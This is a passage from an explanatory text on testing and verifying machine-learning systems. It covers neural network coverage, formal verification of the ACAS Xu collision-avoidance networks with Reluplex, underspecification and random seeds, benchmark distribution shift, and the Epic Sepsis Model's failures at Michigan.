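Kim and colleagues nevertheless defend coverage against a common criticism. They argue that coverage and fault detection are separate goals, since a suite made only of adversarial examples can reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary situations untested. By this reasoning, the weak correlations that Harel-Canada and colleagues found do not rule out coverage as a measure of breadth. Kim and colleagues also report that Input Domain Coverage, which counts combinations of input features and ignores neurons, correlates strongly with fault detection. Researchers continue to develop neuron measures as well, and a group from Nanjing University presented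 new probabilistic ones at the software conference Internetware in 2025.

Individual neurons cannot be traced to requirements, so an inactive neuron does not indicate an unwanted function or a missing requirement the way unreached code does in flight software. Even full neuron coverage would not establish how often the network will err under present or changed conditions.

### A lookup table in 45 small networks

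The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, is a family of systems that warn an aircraft about others nearby. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise turns to the left or right. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft mathematically and computed a score for each possible instruction in each situation. They stored the scores in a table that originally took up hundreds of gigabytes.

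*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains that the designers first thinned out the table where neighbouring scores were similar. This left 120 million situations with five scores each, still over 2 gigabytes. Existing avionics computers could manage about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table. The network needed only 2.4 megabytes, but running it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, too slow for a system that may have to track 30 aircraft and give new advice every second.

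They solved this by splitting the job among 45 small networks. Seven numbers describe an encounter:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two are no longer safely separated in height
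- the previous advisory

The time has nine possible settings and the previous advisory has five, and each of the 45 combinations has its own network. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs and outputs scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. Only one network has to run for each situation, so the system is slightly faster than the table.

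Julian and colleagues compared the networks with the table in 10 million simulated encounters. The first set of small networks had a near collision in 1.85 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. After two changes to the training data, the networks' rate fell to 1.45, though they reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. These results are statistical and depend on the mix of encounters simulated. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that even millions of simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every situation.

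### How Reluplex proves a requirement

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that can prove that the ACAS Xu networks meet a requirement. The method searches for an input that violates the requirement. If it can show that no such input exists, it has proved the requirement.

An invented network with one input *x* and two ReLU neurons illustrates this. The neurons compute *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, 1 − *x*), and the network outputs *y* = *a* + *b*. The requirement is that *y* does not exceed 2.5 for any *x* from −1 to 2. Each neuron is either active, passing on its sum, or inactive, outputting zero, so there are four combinations to check.

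- If only *b* is active, *x* is at most 0 and *y* = 1 − *x*, which is at most 2.
- If both are active, *x* is between 0 and 1 and *y* = *x* + 1 − *x* = 1.
- If only *a* is active, *x* is at least 1 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 2.
- If both are inactive, *x* would have to be at most 0 and at least 1, which is impossible.

Three short calculations and one contradiction prove the requirement for infinitely many inputs, but only within the stated region. If *x* can go up to 3, then *x* = 3 gives *y* = 3, which violates the requirement.

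Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, a network is linear, and computers can solve linear problems efficiently. The difficulty is that there are so many combinations of states. Each ACAS Xu network that Katz and colleagues checked has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids trying most combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The program starts with a trial value for every neuron, allows some values to violate the constraints, and corrects them one at a time. If it has to correct the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, active and inactive. It also works out how large or small each neuron's sum can be in the region under study. A neuron whose sum cannot be negative there must be active and needs no split. Katz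 and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the program to settle all the others this way.

### One requirement in full

Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements. One of them states that if an intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, it covers every input for which

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
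- the intruder's direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead,
- the intruder's relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, where *π*, about 3.14, would be exactly opposite,
- the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second, and
- the intruder's speed is at least 960 feet per second.

For all these inputs, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, which marks the best advisory. The requirement applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the two aircraft will stay separated in height for at least another minute. Reluplex proved the requirement for all 42 in just under eight hours.

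Two aircraft approaching at these speeds cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, so the proof does not establish that a warning comes early enough to help. The requirement also covers headings on only one side of exactly head-on. Headings are measured from −*π* to *π*, and the requirement omits the mirror-image range from −*π* to −3.10, so the proof does not cover that range either.

The results for all ten requirements were mixed.

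| Situation and required behaviour | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, violated in 35 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
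| Four requirements for a specific advisory in a specific region | 1 each | All proved |
| Large separation in height: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| Large separation in height after a weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left again | 1 | Violated |

### Why the proof needs no input distribution

The violation rate within the region is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *v*(*x*) over all its inputs, where *P*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* in use, and *v*(*x*) is 1 if the network violates the requirement at *x* and 0 otherwise. A statistical test estimates this sum from a sample, so the estimate applies only while *P* stays the same. A proof shows that *v*(*x*) is zero everywhere in the region, so the sum is zero whatever *P* is. The proof therefore doesn't require knowing how often head-on encounters occur.

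A change in the mix of encounters therefore cannot invalidate the proof. But an encounter outside the region can still go wrong, including a kind that nobody foresaw. If the right response changes, perhaps because of new rules about who must give way, the proof remains valid, but only for an outdated requirement.

The proof also covers only a single network, not the complete collision-avoidance system. Because sensors are imperfect, ACAS Xu considers several possible positions of the intruder and averages each advisory's scores, weighted by likelihood. The advisory with the lowest average is best. Suppose two positions are equally likely, and the scores for "clear of conflict", left and right are 2, 1 and 10 for the first position and 2, 10 and 1 for the second. "Clear of conflict" is not the best advisory for either position, but it has the lowest average, at 2 compared with 5.5 for each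 turn. A requirement that holds for every single input can therefore fail after averaging, so a proof about the complete system would also have to analyse that step.

### Rounding errors

Mathematical proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. If a proof guarantees a margin of only a billionth between two scores, a rounding error on the aircraft's computer could reverse their order. The requirement would then fail on an input that the proof covers.

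The program that searches for the proof can make rounding errors too. Reluplex checks its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are correct.

The problem remains unsolved, and it has complicated the field's annual contest, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Earlier rules accepted a counterexample that missed the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a requirement while another "disproved" it, and both answers counted as correct. In 2026, the organisers used a counterexample to reject another tool's proof only if the counterexample satisfied the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues concede that cases very close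 to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

### From aircraft positions to images

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Many now compute a range of possible values for each neuron, layer by layer, and split the input region only when the ranges are too wide. In the invented network above, both neurons lie between 0 and 2 when *x* runs from −1 to 2, so the output is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove a limit of 2.5. After splitting the region at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the same calculation gives at most 2 in each part, which proves the limit. Graphics processors can do these calculations for many neurons at once.

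Eight teams took part in VNN-COMP 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The benchmarks now range from the ACAS Xu networks to vision transformers and the image classifier VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Each benchmark has a time limit of six hours, whereas Reluplex took over four days on the first requirement in the table above.

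The tools may not be able to prove every requirement set for a network that appears in the benchmarks. Difficulty also depends on the size of the input region, because most ReLUs cannot change state within a very small region. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

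Image networks are harder to verify partly because they are larger and partly because their correct behaviour is hard to specify. For ACAS Xu, "directly ahead" is a range of angles, and engineers can consult the original table when they are unsure what the network should do. A pedestrian detector has no such table, and nobody can write inequalities on millions of pixel values that hold for all pictures containing a pedestrian and for no others.

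Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one correctly labelled photograph and show that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount *ε*. A tool could also check one road photograph at every level of darkening, which would address the guardrail error that DeepXplore found. But each proof covers only variations of a single photograph. If a tool proves robustness for 900 of 1,000 test photographs, 90 percent is a sample estimate, and applying it to future photographs requires assuming, as with any held-out test, that they come from the same distribution.

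### Whether a wrong prediction is a bug

Pei and colleagues describe the disagreements they found as erroneous behaviour, comparable to bugs in ordinary programs. Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, questioned this comparison in his 2020 essay *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*. A bug is a departure from a specification, so a sorting program that puts even one list in the wrong order has a bug. But developers use machine learning largely because they cannot write a specification. They expect the model to make some mistakes, so one missed pedestrian does not show that they built it incorrectly.

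Kästner compares training a model to working out requirements. The model is a kind of specification derived from data, and the useful question is whether it fits its purpose well enough. Testing on held-out data is then validation (checking whether people are building the right thing) rather than verification (checking whether the product matches its specification). On this view, developers should judge a model by how often it errs and how serious the consequences are.

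The opposing view is that engineers often know some requirements even when they cannot write a complete specification. For example, slightly darkening an image of a road should not make a car turn the other way, and a collision-avoidance system should not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. A single violation is a defect in the ordinary sense, and an average error rate can hide it.

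The two violated requirements for ACAS Xu support both positions. Thirty-five networks violated the first by rating "clear of conflict" as the worst advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The researchers judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so the requirement had been too strict. One network violated the second by disagreeing with the original table about what to do after a weak left turn. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers treated it as a fault to correct by retraining.

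After retraining a network, engineers would have to re-prove every requirement that applies to it. ACAS Xu uses 45 separate networks, so the proofs for the other 44 would remain valid.

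## Models with equal test scores that fail differently

Retraining a network can change its behaviour even when the data, the code and the test score all stay the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identify this as a key reason why models perform worse than expected in real use. They call a pipeline, the full procedure for training and validating a model, underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong held-out scores. These models may behave very differently after release, but the pipeline provides no basis for choosing between them.

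### How a random start can decide the outcome

Training begins with random parameters and usually presents the examples in random order. The random seed is the number that determines both.

An invented example shows how the seed can matter. A model grades eye disease from two readings, *a* and *b*, as *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*. The correct grade always equals *a*, which measures damage to the retina. Reading *b* comes from the image's colouring, and with the training hospital's camera it equals *a* in every photograph. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore give the correct grade for every training photograph and every held-out photograph from the same camera.

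Because the two readings are identical, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. Suppose one seed starts the weights at 0.3 and −0.1. Training adds 0.4 to each and stops at 0.7 and 0.3. Another seed starts them at −0.1 and 0.3, and training stops at 0.3 and 0.7. Both models have zero error.

Now a clinic buys a camera for which *b* is always 0. For a patient whose correct grade is 10, the first model outputs 7 and the second outputs 3. A million more held-out photographs from the old camera would not have revealed this difference between the models, but a few photographs in which *a* and *b* differ would have.

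### The retraining experiments

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in realistic pipelines. They retrained models with only the random seed changed, confirmed that the copies had nearly the same held-out scores, and then gave them stress tests. A stress test measures a model on inputs that differ from its training data in a chosen way, or on a subgroup that the overall score could hide. Four of the cases were:

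- **Corrupted photographs.** Copies of an image classifier had almost identical accuracy on ordinary pictures. On some kinds of digitally damaged pictures, their accuracies were much further apart.
- **Eye scans.** Copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease had similar scores on cameras from the training data, but differed more on a type of camera that the training data did not include.
- **Skin images.** The researchers compared copies of a model for skin conditions separately for each skin type. The overall score concealed differences among the copies, though this analysis was exploratory and is weaker evidence than the camera result.
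- **Patient records.** Copies of a model that predicts acute kidney injury responded differently when the researchers shifted the timing of the records. Timing partly reflects how a hospital organises its work, so a model that relies on it may fail when the routine changes.

Underspecification is a separate problem from misleading training data. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass, all copies may learn to look for grass and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. In an underspecified pipeline, some copies may recognize the cow on the beach and others may not, and engineers cannot tell which from the held-out score.

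### Consequences for both treatments

A larger held-out test measures each copy's error rate more precisely, but the copies still score the same. To find out how much of a model's behavior the pipeline leaves undetermined, a statistician has to train several copies and measure how much their results vary on shifted data. A confidence interval computed from one model's test cases doesn't include this variation.

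Engineers can no longer rely on a controlled process to guarantee a consistent product. A company can freeze and document its data, code and settings and still get a different model from the next run. Recording the seed may make the run repeatable, but the choice of seed remains arbitrary. The team therefore has to repeat the stress tests and any proofs after each retraining.

A stress test can add a requirement that the training examples left out, such as "the grade must not depend on the camera", and the team can reject copies that fail it. But if the team picks the copy with the best stress-test score, that score will tend to overstate the copy's accuracy. Suppose ten copies are each right 80 percent of the time under stress, and the team tests each on 100 pictures. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 86 percent through luck alone. An unbiased estimate of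 the chosen copy's accuracy requires fresh pictures.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

There is good evidence that benchmark scores remain informative when conditions change, so the long competition to raise them was not largely wasted. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs of many kinds of object. They drew new pictures from the original sources, followed the original selection and labelling procedures as closely as they could, and then tested models from a decade of research.

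| Benchmark and model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet, top model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, a straight line predicts the new accuracy well:

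new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

A model that scores 70 percent on the original test should therefore score about 57.5 percent on the new one, and a model that scores 80 percent should score about 68.6 percent.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because the new ImageNet test has 10,000 pictures and its 95 percent confidence intervals are at most about one point either way. Another possible cause was overfitting to the test set, since researchers had spent years adjusting their models to improve their scores on it. But later models gained more on the new pictures than on the old ones, as the slope of 1.11 shows, whereas overfitting should have made them gain less. Recht and colleagues note that this does not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy on new pictures by the same amount.

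Their leading explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder. At least ten online workers judged each picture, selecting it if it showed a given object. The researchers built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool, with pictures that an average of 73, 85 and 93 percent of workers had selected. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test for the first set, 3.2 points lower for the second and 2.1 points higher for the third. Changing a detail of the selection procedure thus moved accuracy by about 14 points, although all the pictures had correct labels and came from the same website.

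These results support using held-out tests to choose between models, but they give much less support for relying on the accuracy figure itself. An engineer who required 80 percent accuracy would have accepted the top ImageNet model on the old test and rejected it on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the top model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent, although its accuracy fell only from 98.4 to 95.5 percent.

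### Why accuracies can fall along a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the pattern but do not claim it is the true explanation. Each model has a skill *s*, each picture has a difficulty *τ*, and the model answers correctly with probability Φ(*s* − *τ*), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

Suppose that all pictures in the old test have difficulty 0 and all those in the new test have difficulty 0.5. A model with skill 2 falls from Φ(2) = 97.7 percent to Φ(1.5) = 93.3 percent. A model with skill 1 falls from 84.1 to 69.1 percent. The order stays the same, and the better model loses less. If pictures within each test vary in difficulty according to a normal distribution, the relation becomes

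Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *u* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *v*,

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, and *u* and *v* depend only on the two tests. Plotted on this transformed scale, called the probit scale, the accuracies lie on a straight line.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines using more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which copy the answers of similar training examples, to modern neural networks. The fit was often very close. *R*², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the new ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite images, with training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

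This is compatible with underspecification, because a line through models of very different quality can have a high *R*² even if models with equal old accuracy differ a little in new accuracy. If old accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the line has a slope of 1, and new accuracies scatter around it with a standard deviation of one point, *R*² is still about 0.996. A difference of one point may still determine whether a safety-critical system meets its target.

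The mathematical model assumes that each network has a single skill that counts on both tests, but the two eye-disease models performed equally well with one camera and not with another. Whether a held-out score predicts behaviour under shift therefore depends on whether the new conditions require abilities that the old test measured.

### Where the line breaks

The most serious exception in the experiments by Miller and colleagues was in detecting tumour tissue. They trained models on slide images from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital with different staining and imaging procedures. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

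These models differed in design as well as random seed, so the seed does not explain the whole range. Results still varied widely when the researchers averaged ten training runs for each design. Training with strongly altered copies of the images reduced the variation but did not remove it. Starting from networks trained on ImageNet did not strengthen the link between the two accuracies.

The pattern also broke down when the researchers added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, with an *R*² of only 0.44. Neighbouring pixels in natural pictures tend to vary together, and when the noise varied together in the same way, *R*² rose to 0.93. This agrees with Miller and colleagues' theory for simple classifiers, in which a line appears if the shift changes nothing about this joint variation except its overall scale. They acknowledge that real images are far more complicated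 than the theory.

A model with a higher held-out score can even do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that held-out accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can be negatively correlated when the training data combines wrong labels with nuisance features that have no bearing on the answer. Choosing the model with the best held-out score would then be a mistake. They also proved that these conditions can force a linear classifier to have a large error on shifted data.

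Miller (2022) concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that benchmark scores are typically valid for the population they sample but face serious problems beyond it. He found the same pattern in a reading-comprehension benchmark, where scores fell on text from new sources but models mostly kept their order. A team that expects a particular shift can check whether models' scores before and after it fall on a line if it has labelled examples from the new conditions, but it will have none for a shift that nobody foresaw.

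### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a large model that has already been trained on a broad collection of data. This earlier training is called pretraining. For language models, there is evidence that the random seed matters less than the data. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Two models trained on the same text to similar training losses also had closely matched losses on later tasks, even if one was a transformer and the other had a very different design. Changing the pretraining text substantially shifted the relation between training loss and loss on later tasks, while model size and training settings had little or no effect on it.

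These are average losses, and averages can match while individual answers differ. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this with two copies of a pretrained model, trained further on the same task with different random seeds. Both have 60 percent accuracy, but their predictions agree on only 20 percent of cases. For yes-or-no questions, that is the lowest agreement possible at this accuracy. A patient could receive a different answer depending on which copy a hospital installed.

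Most direct tests of the pretraining seed have used small models. van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most runs trained similarly, but a few were outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that copies assign to the next piece of text. Late in training, copies of the larger models became more alike again, but copies of the smaller ones never did. Copies agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones. If the same holds for rare situations, copies will differ most where tests have the fewest examples.

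Large commercial models are too expensive to retrain dozens of times for such a comparison, but outsiders can compare finished models from different companies. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave six models multiple-choice medical questions with images, then removed the images. On questions from the medical journal JAMA, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored almost the same with images, at 84.84 and 84.75 percent. Without them, Gemini fell to 74.93 percent and o3 only to 82.65. Both models have since been replaced by newer ones. Because the two came from separate pipelines, this is not underspecification in the strict sense, but it does show that models with nearly equal scores can behave differently.

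A model that makes good use of images should lose accuracy when they are removed, so the smaller drop is not necessarily the better result. Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 questions from another medical journal that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 still answered 37.71 percent correctly, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. GPT-4o got only 3.4 percent because it often declined to answer. It did far worse on accuracy, but better against a requirement that a model must not diagnose from a missing scan. Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as correct behaviour before the stress test is run.

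A more accurate classifier can be worse at recognising unfamiliar inputs, which a system must do to hand difficult cases to a person. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports that, across image classifiers, this ability first rises with held-out accuracy and then falls. Performance also depends on how well the detection method suits the classifier's training. A team that switches to a more accurate classifier may therefore weaken its safety monitor, so it should test the classifier and monitor together.

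### Stress tests in practice

D'Amour and colleagues called on developers to account explicitly for underspecification in any pipeline meant for real-world use. When the group first circulated its results in 2020, medicine already had reporting standards for studies of AI systems. These standards specify what researchers should disclose, but they do not limit how much accuracy a model may lose with a new camera or require developers to compare several retrained copies.

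Researchers were slow to adopt even the simpler precaution of varying the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* cites a 2022 analysis of 85 language-processing papers, more than half of which may have misused random seeds. Twenty-four used one fixed seed, so their results could not show how much another training run would have differed.

In September 2025, Gu and colleagues were still urging the field to judge medical models by robustness and sound reasoning as well as by leaderboard scores. Newer models generally did modestly better than older ones under their stress tests. They also found that developers treat widely used medical benchmarks as interchangeable, although the benchmarks measure quite different abilities. One set of questions depends heavily on the images, while many questions in another can be answered from the text alone. A rule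 that only required "a stress test" would let developers choose one that their model passes easily. A useful rule would have to specify the change in conditions and the largest acceptable loss of performance, and apply to the exact model that goes into service.

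## A hospital sepsis model meets new patients and a pandemic

The Epic Sepsis Model is a computer program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals installed the model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and found it did much worse than its developer had reported. Six months after the period they studied, as Covid-19 patients were arriving, the hospital switched off the alerts.

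### A model that came with the records software

Epic Systems sells electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The first version of its sepsis model, released in 2018, is a logistic regression. It multiplies facts from the patient's record, including whether the patient has received antibiotics, by fixed weights and turns the sum into a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic developed the model on data from three unnamed healthcare organisations, none of them Michigan's (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). The software recalculates each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan chose 6.

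Hospitals had relied on simple rules based on signs of inflammation. Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians* says that these rules were too broad, since even a patient in labour could meet them, and that the company's model correctly identified more patients with fewer alerts. The model's information sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 5, 3 and 2. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an average AUROC of 0.5.

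A hospital was therefore buying what looked like ordinary software, with a fixed formula, a recommended setting and a performance figure. Epic said that such models need local analysis and tuning, and it supplied a tool for testing the model on a hospital's own patients, but no regulator required such a test before installation. The US Food and Drug Administration first cleared a continuous AI sepsis monitor, a competitor's product, in May 2026, according to a company announcement in Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

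### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis with criteria from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or with diagnostic codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95 percent confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). The published counts give the following results at Michigan's threshold.

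| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that the model flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33 percent. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, here 843 of 6,971, or 12 percent. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the number would be 109 if staff responded every time the score crossed the threshold and looked for sepsis occurring within the next four hours.

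The model did better than chance. It flagged 18 percent of stays and found 843 sepsis cases, while flagging the same number of stays at random would have found about 460. But clinicians were already treating many of those patients. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 stays with an alert. A large number of unhelpful alerts can cause alert fatigue, in which staff start to ignore them.

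The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 is due partly to new patients and partly to a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's account of the study, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use differently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. A hospital comparing the two figures could easily attribute the effect of this difference to new patients.

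### Credit for patients already in treatment

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the score rises above 6 at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 11:00. A test that includes every score before 11:00 counts this as a warning 45 minutes early, although the doctor already suspected sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the later Michigan work, suspects that some of the model's input data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

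Kamran and colleagues measured how much this matters, using 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. The earliest cut-off was the time of the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, if that order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
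|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first such order or the criteria, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, flagged patients were no more likely to have sepsis than patients in general. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria, so this cut-off matters for most patients the model should help.

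Part of the drop occurs because less information is available early in a stay. The researchers built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they moved the cut-off earlier. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that Epic's model depended more on what clinicians had already done. The orders are also an imperfect sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, since a doctor may request a lactate test for another reason.

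An ordinary held-out test would not have exposed this weakness, because records set aside from the same hospitals contain the same antibiotic orders. A larger test would only have measured the inflated score more precisely. The evaluation lacked a check that warnings arrived before staff acted, a requirement any clinician could have stated.

### More alerts from fewer patients

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems as Covid-19 arrived. They aligned the counts by the week of each hospital's first case and included at most one alert per patient per day.

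| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains only part of the rise. Even if none of the 3,525 patients missing from the later count would have triggered an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would give an alert rate of 14 percent. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from higher scores among the usual kinds of patients.

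Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the alerts as spurious and say that the pandemic had "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". One of them chaired the hospital committee that decided to pause the alerts. Their explanation is plausible, since a fever that once pointed to a bacterial infection might now come from the new virus.

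There is little published evidence for that explanation, however. The study of 24 hospitals did not measure accuracy, and it notes that even correct alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Kamran and colleagues cite a later study in which the model distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it about equally well whether or not they had Covid-19, despite a large difference in the number of alerts.

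These findings are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose three patients score 2, 4 and 7, and only the last has sepsis. If the model alerts at scores of 6 or higher, it sends one correct alert. If an epidemic then adds 4 points to every score, the scores become 6, 8 and 11, and the model sends three alerts, two of them false. The AUROC is a perfect 1 in both cases. If something like this happened in 2020, raising the threshold would have removed many of the false alerts.

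None of this required a change to the code. The formula had fixed weights, so the same record would have produced the same score in February and in April, and any test that compared the program with its written design would still have passed. Some shifts on Finlayson and colleagues' checklist for hospitals resemble ordinary software faults. For instance, an update to the records system can change the definition of a variable that the model uses. Engineers can trace and correct that, but they could not correct a change in what a fever indicated. Michigan could act because nurses reported the problem and a committee had the authority to turn the alerts off.

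### Splitting a fall in performance

A hospital in this position needs to know how much of the drop in the model's performance comes from a different mix of patients and how much from a changed relation between signs and disease. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) propose a way to separate the two in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

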